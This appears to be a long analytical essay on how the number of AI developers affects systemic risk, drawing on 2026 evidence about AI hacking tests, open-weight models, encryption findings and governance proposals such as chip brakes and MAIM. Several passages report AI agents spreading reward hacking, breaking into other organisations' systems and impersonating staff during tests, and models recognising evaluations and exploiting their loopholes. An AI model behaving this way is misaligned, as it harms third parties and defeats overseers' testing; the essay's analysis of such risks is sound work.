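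Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, placed agents in networks of 256. Among agents with a neighbour that cheated, 44 per cent cheated too, compared with 2 per cent of the others. In separate experiments, most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. These agents could see one another's work, which rival companies usually keep private, so the result matters most where agents from different developers work together.

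When actors share a system, failures are rarer but each one affects more actors. Suppose fifty actors use fifty separate systems, five systems with ten users each, or one shared system, and each system has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in any year.

| Separate systems | Actors hit by each failure | At least one failure in 20 years | At least one escape, if 90% are contained | At least one escape, if none are contained |
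|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 63% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 5 | 10 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 50 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 2.0% |

In every row, an average of one actor fails over the 20 years. In each of the last three columns, the risk falls as more actors share a system. But the share of failures that people can contain probably falls too, because fewer unaffected actors remain to help. With fifty separate systems, 90 per cent containment might be realistic, which gives a 9.5 per cent chance of an escape. With one system, nobody is left to contain a failure, so the chance of an escape is 2 per cent.

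The single system would therefore be the better choice only if all fifty actors failing at once were less than about five times as bad as one actor's escaped failure. That seems unlikely if recovery depends on someone still having working AI, as recovery in the ten-bank example depended on the surviving banks.

### More actors as defenders

The analysis so far has assumed that the share of failures the world contains does not depend on the number of actors. Supporters of a multipolar world would object that each new developer can also help stop the others' failures, and the arithmetic strongly supports this objection. If each of the other actors has an independent 10 per cent chance of stopping any given failure, one actor's failure escapes with probability 0.9^(N−1), where N is the number of actors. That probability is 66 per cent with five actors and 0.6 per cent with fifty.

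| Actors | At least one escape in 20 years | The same, if nobody can stop a tenth of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 6.4% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 8.6% |
| 20 | 5.3% | 8.5% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 10.0% |

In the middle column, risk rises with the number of actors up to about ten and then falls, and fifty actors are safer than one. In the last column, a tenth of failures are of a kind that no other actor can stop, such as a germ that spreads before anyone has a vaccine, or a flaw that all the defenders share. The benefit of a large group then almost disappears, and with a hundred actors the risk rises to 18 per cent. People who disagree about whether more actors add risk are therefore largely disagreeing about what share of failures are of this kind, and nobody has a good estimate of that share for AI.

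Competition may also make developers more careful. According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes that public results will start a "race to the top" on safety. A single developer would have no rival to lose customers to, and outsiders could not compare its models with a rival's.

The first row of the table also leaves out the main objection to having only one holder of advanced AI: nobody could check its power. If a lone developer had a 10 per cent chance of using its position to seize control, that risk would outweigh the benefit of having fewer accidents. The experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* put both the centralisation of power and competition between developers among the most severe risks, and changing the number of developers to reduce one could make the other worse.

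Some defenders, however, add little risk. Gray Swan and the UK's institute examine other people's models without building a rival, and a hospital can protect its computers without training an AI that might escape. A world with five developers and hundreds of organisations able to detect and repair the damage those developers cause would get much of the protection in the middle column without fifty chances of starting a disaster. But testers and hospitals could do less than a rival developer to restrain a company that meant to seize power.

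## Evidence from AI systems in 2025 and 2026

Researchers and governments have begun to measure some of the things that affect the chance that an AI developer causes a disaster, such as what a cyberattack costs and how well an AI agent can carry one out, though nobody can yet measure the chance itself. These measurements go out of date quickly, so the most useful ones come from the last few months of 2026.

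### Falling prices and open-weight models

Cheap AI lets a small actor attempt things that used to need a large budget. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

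Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice. One reader added that real work involves retries, checks and a person's approval, so its price probably falls more slowly than benchmarks suggest. Another pointed out that AI companies lose money, so investors are paying part of the cost. Both objections matter to a hospital that wants to rely on AI for years, but they matter less to a criminal, who can let most attempts fail, needs nobody's approval and pays the same subsidised price as everyone else.

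A company that sells access to its AI can turn a customer away, but nobody can cut off a person who has downloaded an open-weight model. Refusing access can therefore keep an ability from attackers only for roughly as long as open-weight models take to catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long these models took to match earlier scores by the best closed models. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a lag of about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can complete.

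The lag is longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on a set of security tests, scored as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, so if that gap holds, an open-weight model will match it by about May or June 2027.

A six-month head start is useful if defenders spend it repairing their systems with better AI than most attackers have. But Slammer's victims had not installed a patch that had been available for about six months.

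### A simulated company with nobody on guard

The UK's AISI ran the most demanding public test of AI hacking in November 2026. It built Zero Energy, a simulated network for an imaginary company doing sensitive commercial research. In earlier tests of this kind, AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find, but it did not do so this time. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as threat-modelled, meaning its designers had worked out the likely attacks and planned against them.

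AISI told each model to break in without human help. The table combines the results from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
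| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to stay difficult for much longer. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests. In April 2026, AISI had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a small, weakly defended network with a planted route.

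At $168 a run, someone with $10,000 could afford 59 hacking attempts. If the price fell 13-fold in a year, as the price of having AI answer exam questions has, the same money would buy more than 750. This extrapolates from a different kind of task, but even a much slower fall would let many more people afford serious attacks.

The test was easier than a real attack in two important ways. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they began roughly where an intruder would be after first breaking in. The network also had automatic security controls but no security team to detect and respond to intruders, so the result doesn't show that either model could stay hidden or do lasting damage on a live network. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search.

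The missing security team matters because these attacks took hours. Suppose a team has a 5 per cent chance of noticing an intruder in each hour. It would catch 89 per cent of attacks lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, but only 55 per cent of those lasting 15.4 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5.3 hours, and the team would catch about 24 per cent of attacks that fast. Greater speed alone makes an AI harder to stop, although a faster attacker might also be easier to notice in any given hour.

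These models may also be weakest at evading detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every simulated network attack and every exercise in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94 and 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52 per cent on evading detection, against 51 for the older model. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI's later results seem to contradict this, but the head start in AISI's test may explain part of the difference, and the two organisations may define "hardened" differently.

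AISI switched off OpenAI's safeguards for the test, so members of the public could not expect the same help from the released model. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of getting past Astra's safeguards at least once. OpenAI tries to prevent this by monitoring high-risk users more closely and refusing them a wider range of requests. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and use it unmonitored. Once those models catch up with Astra, AISI's test will therefore be a better guide to what attackers can do than OpenAI's refusal rate.

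### Attacks on real organisations

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used agent software originally written to help organisations test their own defences. They ran it on cheap open models or on closed ones, using illegally resold access. Attackers reportedly used one of these tools in October to compromise the European Commission.

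The NCSC found that the attackers exploited familiar kinds of weaknesses but searched for them in a new way. An AI agent can check everything, learns immediately from its failures and costs little to run many times, so it may find in minutes a forgotten password or key that would once have gone unnoticed for years. These agents are noisy and easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that later versions may not be.

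The agency judged that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, which is encouraging because organisations already know what to do. But good practice would also have stopped Slammer and WannaCry. Even when careful organisations can prevent an attack, the total damage depends on how many others are careless and who relies on them.

Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, a more than sevenfold increase in the daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't show how many. It also goes by the date organisations reported a breach, not the date it happened. The increase is good evidence that something changed in the autumn, but weaker evidence of how much AI contributed.

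### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders have used the same technology on a large scale. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in early November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in one month.

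It is hard to tell from these figures who is ahead. Repairs give defenders the advantage only once few flaws are left to find, and nobody knows how many Linux still has. It would be a better sign if equally thorough searches started finding fewer new flaws, because that would suggest the flaws were running out.

In a two-week trial of defensive use, AISI staff used several leading models to search for security flaws in a test version of their own research platform, and AISI reports that they found and fixed several real ones. This small case study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much longer the work would have taken without AI. But AISI uses the platform in its work, which makes the trial more realistic in that respect than an attack on an imaginary company.

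Restrictions meant to stop attackers have sometimes obstructed defenders too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that the leading models were frequently refusing requests from many security workers. OpenAI responded by offering vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Days earlier, it had said it would delay Astra because of the hacking abilities it had found in testing. OpenAI has since offered approved security workers a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra as well. This lets some defenders use strong AI before attackers can, provided the vetting is good and access reaches the hospitals and small firms that need the most help.

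The NCSC still expects attackers to benefit more in the short term. Dave Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. The consequences of a mistake help to explain the imbalance. An attacker whose agent crashes a stranger's server has lost one target, whereas a hospital whose defensive agent shuts down the wrong server may have to cancel operations. Better and more predictable AI would reduce this disadvantage, so it may not be permanent.

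### Help with laboratory work

Cyberattacks are the easiest harm to measure because researchers can build a fake company and let an AI attack it. They can't release a pathogen to study its effects. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most evidence about biology therefore comes from written tests, and in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because such tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

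Someone who passes a written test may still fail at laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is the best direct evidence available, and it counts against the idea that chatbots had already made beginners into capable biologists.

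A trial of this size could easily miss a moderate effect, though. If the two groups were equal in size and 10 per cent of the unaided novices finished the tasks, the AI would have had to raise that to about 27 per cent for the trial to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The trial would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate, and for a germ that spreads by itself, doubling the number of people who can make it would matter a great deal.

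Later models may also do better than the ones Hong and colleagues tested. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in 2026, as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers non-novel weapons. In November the company judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in advance.

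AI may make less difference in biology than in hacking, because a novice still has to handle the materials correctly, and written advice, even if it improves, may not make up for a lack of practice. Companies have also strengthened their safeguards. But the trial tested beginners, and if the 1977 influenza came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, the people responsible were professionals. Nobody has run a comparable trial of how much current AI would help someone already trained.

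### Weaknesses in encryption

Encryption may be the largest shared dependency in computing. Banks, hospitals, governments and individuals nearly everywhere rely on a few standard methods to keep data secret and prove who sent it. In late 2026, unreleased AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use.

The companies have not published those weaknesses. They informed the US government, and American officials urged organisations to switch to newer methods faster. The officials also said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that British authorities regard these findings as separate from the ones Anthropic made public on 30 November.

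Anthropic's published results concern *lattice cryptography*, a family of newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Three of its four papers support the security of some lattice systems. The other describes a new attack on certain lattice problems, which would need a quantum computer to run. The attack takes *quasi-polynomial* time, which means that the work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, n, but much more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. A typical example is n raised to the power log₂ n. For n = 256, the three kinds of growth look like this:

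| Kind of growth | Example | Steps when n = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | n³ | about 17 million |
| Quasi-polynomial | n^(log₂ n) | about 18 billion billion |
| Exponential | 2ⁿ | about 10⁷⁷ |

These examples only show the scale of the difference and are not estimates for Anthropic's algorithm. Encryption designers want the best possible attack to be in the bottom row, so moving a problem up to the middle row seriously weakens security even if the attack remains impractical.

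The attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards that organisations are now adopting, according to a panel of cryptographers in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel expects the attack to improve but still recommends that organisations continue adopting them. NIST, the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in both standards.

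There has been more disagreement about further research. The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography and leave further research to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

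Goldwasser's argument is strong. Two companies found weaknesses at about the same time, though nothing public shows whether they found the same ones. Other developers will soon have equally capable models. Secrecy can give defenders months, but large organisations usually take years to replace their encryption. Some of the harm would also be permanent, because anyone who has been recording encrypted messages could read them once the encryption method failed.

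The disclosure has gone reasonably well so far, partly because few actors were involved. Two companies could agree on what to withhold and tell the same officials. Fifty companies would find that much harder, and a criminal group that made the same discovery would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

### Who noticed, and how soon

In July 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents being tested had entered other organisations' systems. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, detected and stopped one of these intrusions after an earlier internal alert had failed to halt the test. In October, agents in an outside company's evaluation probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists the three events and reports that the agents reached no private data.

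These cases support the containment assumption in one respect, because organisations that had no part in the tests helped to limit the harm. They don't show how often that happens, since undetected intrusions would not appear in any disclosure.

The rise in attacks also took time to become visible. On 3 November, officials still said that experts had not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The two statements measure slightly different things, but together they suggest that a national agency with good access to victims may need about two months to recognise a trend. That is quick compared with how long it took to recognise the amphibian fungus, but slow for software, given that GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack took less than a day.

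Testing before release, which is meant to give earlier warning, has become less dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected until after release. AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling" because it measured what the models did on one network, and they may be capable of more.

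### The damage so far

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported AI-caused damage on the scale of the historical disasters. No AI-assisted attack is known to have stopped a large part of world shipping, as NotPetya did, and no outbreak is known to have begun with a pathogen made with AI's help. The encryption weaknesses have not led to any known data theft.

The attacks the NCSC describes also differ from a worm. People pointed AI agents at one organisation after another, so a breach at one company did not automatically cause the next. Victims could therefore recover while other organisations kept working. None of the published accounts describes an AI system that spread by itself from one organisation to thousands of others.

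But the strongest abilities are very new. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three weeks earlier, and only eight months had passed since AISI first reported that a model could take over even its small, weakly defended network. If AI had a 10 per cent chance each year of causing damage on NotPetya's scale, there would have been a 93 per cent chance of no such damage in those eight months.

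## Measures that could keep one actor's damage from spreading

CrowdStrike could have limited the damage in July 2024 by catching the faulty file in a test on a few of its own machines, sending it to customers in stages, or giving them a quicker way to recover. Most proposals for AI also act before a release, while harm is spreading, or afterwards. Measures that act before release can prevent all of the damage but have to reach every developer, while those that act afterwards work no matter who caused the harm but come too late to prevent some of it.

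### Chips, model weights and the ozone treaty

Some writers on AI governance want to copy the trade rules of the Montreal Protocol, under which members stopped trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Those rules applied to an industry that was unusually easy to regulate. There were few producers, so governments knew whom to regulate. The companies also had substitutes to sell. Customers didn't care whether refrigerants contained chlorine, the harmful ingredient, so DuPont could replace it and go on selling refrigerants.

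The most advanced AI also has few producers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the most advanced work needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. They think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. But open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and their users are scattered like the Chinese foam makers, rather than a few large companies like DuPont.

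Limits on chips also weaken as AI gets cheaper. Suppose a dangerous task needs 1,000 chips, and owning more than 100 requires a licence. If the number of chips needed fell 13-fold a year, as fast as the price of reaching a given test score has, the task would need 77 chips after one year and 6 after two. The number probably falls more slowly, because part of the price fall comes from better chips, but governments would still have to keep tightening the limit.

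Finding substitutes for dangerous models is the bigger problem. The skill at finding software flaws that makes a model dangerous is also what security firms pay for. Developers could sell narrower models for some jobs, but customers who want an agent to do a programmer's work would find them less capable. The ozone treaty also could not take effect until countries with two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it covered had joined, so refusing to join meant losing most of the market. An AI developer shut out of either America or China could still sell in the other.

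In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Vitalik Buterin instead suggested using chips as an emergency brake. Each industrial-scale AI chip would need new signatures every week from three international bodies to keep running. The bodies could withhold their signatures to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. They would have to approve all the chips or none, so they could not favour one owner. When Barings failed, the authorities had a similar pause because exchanges close every weekend, but manufacturers would have to build this brake into chips years before anyone needed it. The signing system would also become a shared dependency.

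Keeping dangerous models from the wrong people also means guarding the model weights, the parameters that anyone would need to run a copy. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI laboratories remarkably lax. Even the US National Security Agency failed to keep secret a hacking tool that was then used in both WannaCry and NotPetya. A leading model takes up far more storage than that tool did, so guards have a better chance of noticing a theft, but a single successful theft would be enough to give the thief a copy.

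### Testing before release

Midgley's team made sure that Freon would not poison anyone or catch fire, but nobody thought to check whether it would damage the ozone layer, which it did. Testing an AI model before release has the same limit. It can reveal dangers that testers already have in mind, such as skill at hacking, but few others.

American government testing of advanced AI models is voluntary. Under an order from June 2026, companies can give the government up to 30 days to assess these models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The order gives the government no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). A classified process determines which models the order covers (the law firm Fenwick, *What the New AI Executive Order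 Means for Businesses That Use AI*). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to some government testing (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished a detailed framework for these tests in August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and asks whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would be a loss, because Britain's AI Security Institute ran the most demanding public hacking test of OpenAI's models.

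The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Power over market access is the closest thing in AI to the ozone treaty's trade rules, because it gives foreign developers a reason to comply. But the Commission can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

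The first serious trial of these powers concerns the AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke into other organisations during tests. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission asked both companies for information in October and may open formal investigations in December or January. But the law exempts research, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the exemption covers these incidents. If it does, the Commission's powers would begin only after the testing stage, when the accidents happened. The SARS infections of 2003 and 2004 are a good argument against applying the exemption, because they too came from research.

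Elsewhere, most risk management is still voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Voluntary rules tend to attract developers who were already fairly careful, and making those developers safer does little to reduce the risk from a careless one.

### Slowing harm down

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026), of the research organisation RAND, expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life. The idea comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems with little slack between their parts, however good the safety devices. Jackson therefore looks for firebreaks, measures that keep an accident from spreading. A company can limit how many orders an agent places in an hour, restrict which systems it can enter, log its actions under its own identity,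 and keep a switch to shut it off.

Limiting how fast machines could contact new addresses could have greatly slowed the Slammer worm. Each infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second and found a new victim about every 14 seconds. If every machine had been limited to ten new addresses a second, finding a victim would have taken about an hour and a half. The table shows how long the worm would have taken to spread from 1 per cent of vulnerable machines to nearly all, if growth had stayed exponential.

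| Machines without the speed limit | Time left once 1% are infected |
|---|---|
| All | about 1 minute |
| 10% | 11 minutes |
| 1% | 1.5 hours |
| None | 7 hours |

Administrators would have had time to block the worm if every machine had the speed limit, but almost none if one machine in ten lacked it. Jackson reports that after the terrorist attacks of 2001, scholars similarly worried that firms would not pay for protection if their less careful partners could still pass the damage on to them. A speed limit would also do less against an AI agent that chose its targets well. NotPetya used stolen passwords and did not need thousands of guesses for each victim.

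Containing harm also depends on someone noticing it. Jackson proposes a public channel for reporting AI misbehaviour, modelled on the American "See Something, Say Something" campaign against terrorism. Reports from developers are useful too, but official reports missed the illicit CFC-11, which scientists found only by measuring the air. Outside monitoring would be harder for AI, because an agent can disguise its traffic, while a manufacturer can't stop its gas from reaching a measuring station. Access to developers' own records therefore matters more.

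Many firms run AI in the same data centre, and Jackson notes that its operator may struggle to tell which customer's system is misbehaving. If the operator can't stop that system alone, it may have to cut off every customer. Using several suppliers helps for the same reason as separating banks into groups, but only if the suppliers are independent of each other. Two security products built on the same AI model could fail together.

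### Backups, spare capacity and manual fallback

Maersk recovered its directory from a server that happened to be offline because of a power cut. Making an offline copy on purpose would have cost the company very little, and this lesson applies almost unchanged to AI. Jackson also wants infrastructure operators to keep manual controls or older systems that work without AI. These are expensive to maintain, and staff need practice using them, but full automation saves less than it seems to if it removes the only means of recovery.

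Scientists usually can't make a vaccine until they know the germ, whereas a company can back up its data before any attack. Governments can also prepare for the wrong germ, as the United States did with swine flu in 1976. Factories and laboratories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine are therefore a better investment than a large stock of one that may never be needed. Banks hold capital on the same principle, since it can absorb a loss from any source.

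These measures cost money that a developer in a race might prefer to spend on getting ahead. Jackson argues that resilience can win the race, because the outcome ultimately depends on AI's benefits minus the losses from its accidents. Suppose the leading country gains 100 a year from AI and loses 95 to accidents. A rival starts three years later with the same gains but loses 5 per cent less to accidents, or 90.25 a year. The leader nets 5 a year and the rival 9.75, so the rival's total net gain overtakes the leader's a little over six years after the leader began.

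The argument depends heavily on accidents being expensive. If they cost the leader only 10 a year, the same 5 per cent saving would be worth 0.5, and the rival would need more than 500 years to catch up. AI accidents have so far been cheap compared with what companies expect to earn, so Jackson's argument is mainly a reason to prepare for a future in which they cost much more, and it is unlikely to persuade a company that doesn't expect that.

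### Defence-first development

Buterin has a broader proposal called *d/acc*, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that people should speed up technologies that protect against harm, including better computer security, protection from airborne disease and infrastructure that can survive a disaster. Their appeal is that they protect people from any attacker, known or unknown, without putting anyone in charge of the world's AI.

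The main difficulty is that many defensive tools can also be used to attack. The models that helped Britain's AI Security Institute repair its own platform resemble the ones that broke into its simulated company, and the attackers of autumn 2026 used software written for testing defences. In both cases, developing the defensive tools faster would also have brought the danger sooner.

Air filters, offline backups and programs mathematically proven to lack certain flaws are of little use to an attacker. The case for d/acc is most convincing for these tools, and governments could pay for far more of them without settling any argument about AI. For tools that help both attackers and defenders, the outcome depends on who gets them first and how quickly they use them. OpenAI's early access for approved security workers is an attempt to give defenders a head start, but it helps only if organizations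 such as hospitals install the repairs.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to stop a state from building a dangerous AI first. If a rival seemed close to building superintelligence, other states would sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage everyone from trying. The name recalls the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which states threaten to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, states would strike before the rival had finished. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes steps that escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with a model's training to destroying data centres.

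For this to work, several things have to be true:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate the others.
2. Leaders believe this, and know that their rivals do.
3. Each side can recognise a dangerous project in time.
4. Each side can disable it.
5. The victim does not answer with a war.

Most critics focus on detection and escalation. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that counting chips and data centres is not enough. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed much less hardware than its American rivals, partly because of better algorithms. A country that buys many chips might also be planning only a national cloud service.

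False alarms could outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that spies would detect such a dangerous project 80 per cent of the time but raise a false alarm about a harmless one 10 per cent of the time. An alarm would then have about a 30 per cent chance of being real. If a government acted on every alarm, most of the projects it sabotaged would be harmless, and it would still miss one dangerous project in five.

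Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to agree on inspections and on a clear order of escalation, so that a first, mild act of sabotage serves as a warning. They also think AI would need months or years to improve itself to superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. This is a fair but partial answer, because rivals will find inspections the hardest part to accept, and without inspections the false alarms remain.

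Escalation is the more serious objection. The leading AI powers, America and China, both have nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes it as hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless research, though the risk would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that MAIM works only if the main decision-makers already believe in it, and that someone may always miss the message. The threat won't deter leaders who doubt it, and leaders who come to believe it in the middle of a crisis may strike early.

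Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined state, since the state would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such a state would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. They are probably right, though slowing a rival achieves less than stopping it.

MAIM would also do little about most of the dangers in the historical cases. It targets large projects by states, and a threat to bomb data centres would not prevent an accident or deter a small group with an open-weight model. Sabotage can also spread far beyond its target, as NotPetya seems to have done.

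Other RAND researchers would rely more on resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests making the AI industry harder to disrupt, so that no state feels it must strike first or win at any cost. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. These proposals conflict with MAIM, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable.

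### Fewer developers

Another remedy is to limit advanced AI to very few developers, which deals directly with the problem of the least careful one. With one developer instead of fifty, accidents can start in fewer places, there are fewer copies to steal, and inspectors can visit every site. A developer without rivals can also spend an extra year on safety without losing customers.

Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how likely the lone developer is to abuse its position. In the earlier example, five developers had a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one serious failure in 20 years, and one developer had a 2 per cent chance. If abuse would be as bad as a serious failure, going from five developers to one makes the world safer only if the chance of abuse is below about 0.4 per cent a year. Few people would trust any company or government that much. If the other four developers would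 help to contain nine failures in ten, the chance of an uncontained failure with five developers falls to about 1 per cent. That is lower than the 2 per cent chance with one developer, even if the lone developer would never abuse its position.

The early history of CFCs suggests another weakness of concentration. At first a single firm made all of them, but this didn't help reveal the danger. Having few producers helped decades later, once scientists outside the industry had found the problem and governments were ready to act. Concentration is therefore much more useful with independent inspectors. Moving toward it may also be dangerous, since a state has the strongest reason to sabotage a rival that is about to gain a monopoly.

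### When warnings lead to agreements

Many people who work on AI governance expect a serious but limited accident to persuade governments to cooperate. Past accidents have had mixed results.

| Warning | International response |
|---|---|
| Three Mile Island reactor accident, 1979 | No treaty, though American operators began inspecting one another's plants |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | The Montreal Protocol, two years later |
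| Chernobyl reactor accident, 1986 | Two binding conventions within five months |
| SARS, 2003 | Stricter reporting under existing health regulations in 2005 |
| Fukushima reactor accident, 2011 | A non-binding action plan |
| COVID-19 | A treaty in 2025, after more than three years of talks and without the United States |

Chernobyl led to agreements quickly because the fallout crossed borders, nobody could seriously dispute where it came from, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had engineers and treaty lawyers whom both sides in the Cold War accepted. The remedy was also simple: a country that has a nuclear accident must tell its neighbours, and others should help. COVID-19 killed far more people, but governments disagreed about its origin and competed for vaccines. The six well-known cases suggest that reaching agreement depends less on the size of a disaster than on the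 preparation before it. They can't show how often warnings work, though, and Fukushima may have produced no new treaty partly because the Chernobyl conventions already existed.

Governments have already had some warnings about AI. Fenwick traces the American order of June 2026 to fears that new models could find weaknesses across the economy before defenders knew of them. Washington responded within months, but its measure was voluntary and only national. Break-ins by AI agents at other organisations that summer led to questions in Europe and perhaps to formal investigations. It was unusually clear who was responsible for them because the companies disclosed what had happened. After a large attack with a stolen or open-weight model, investigators might spend months establishing who was responsible.

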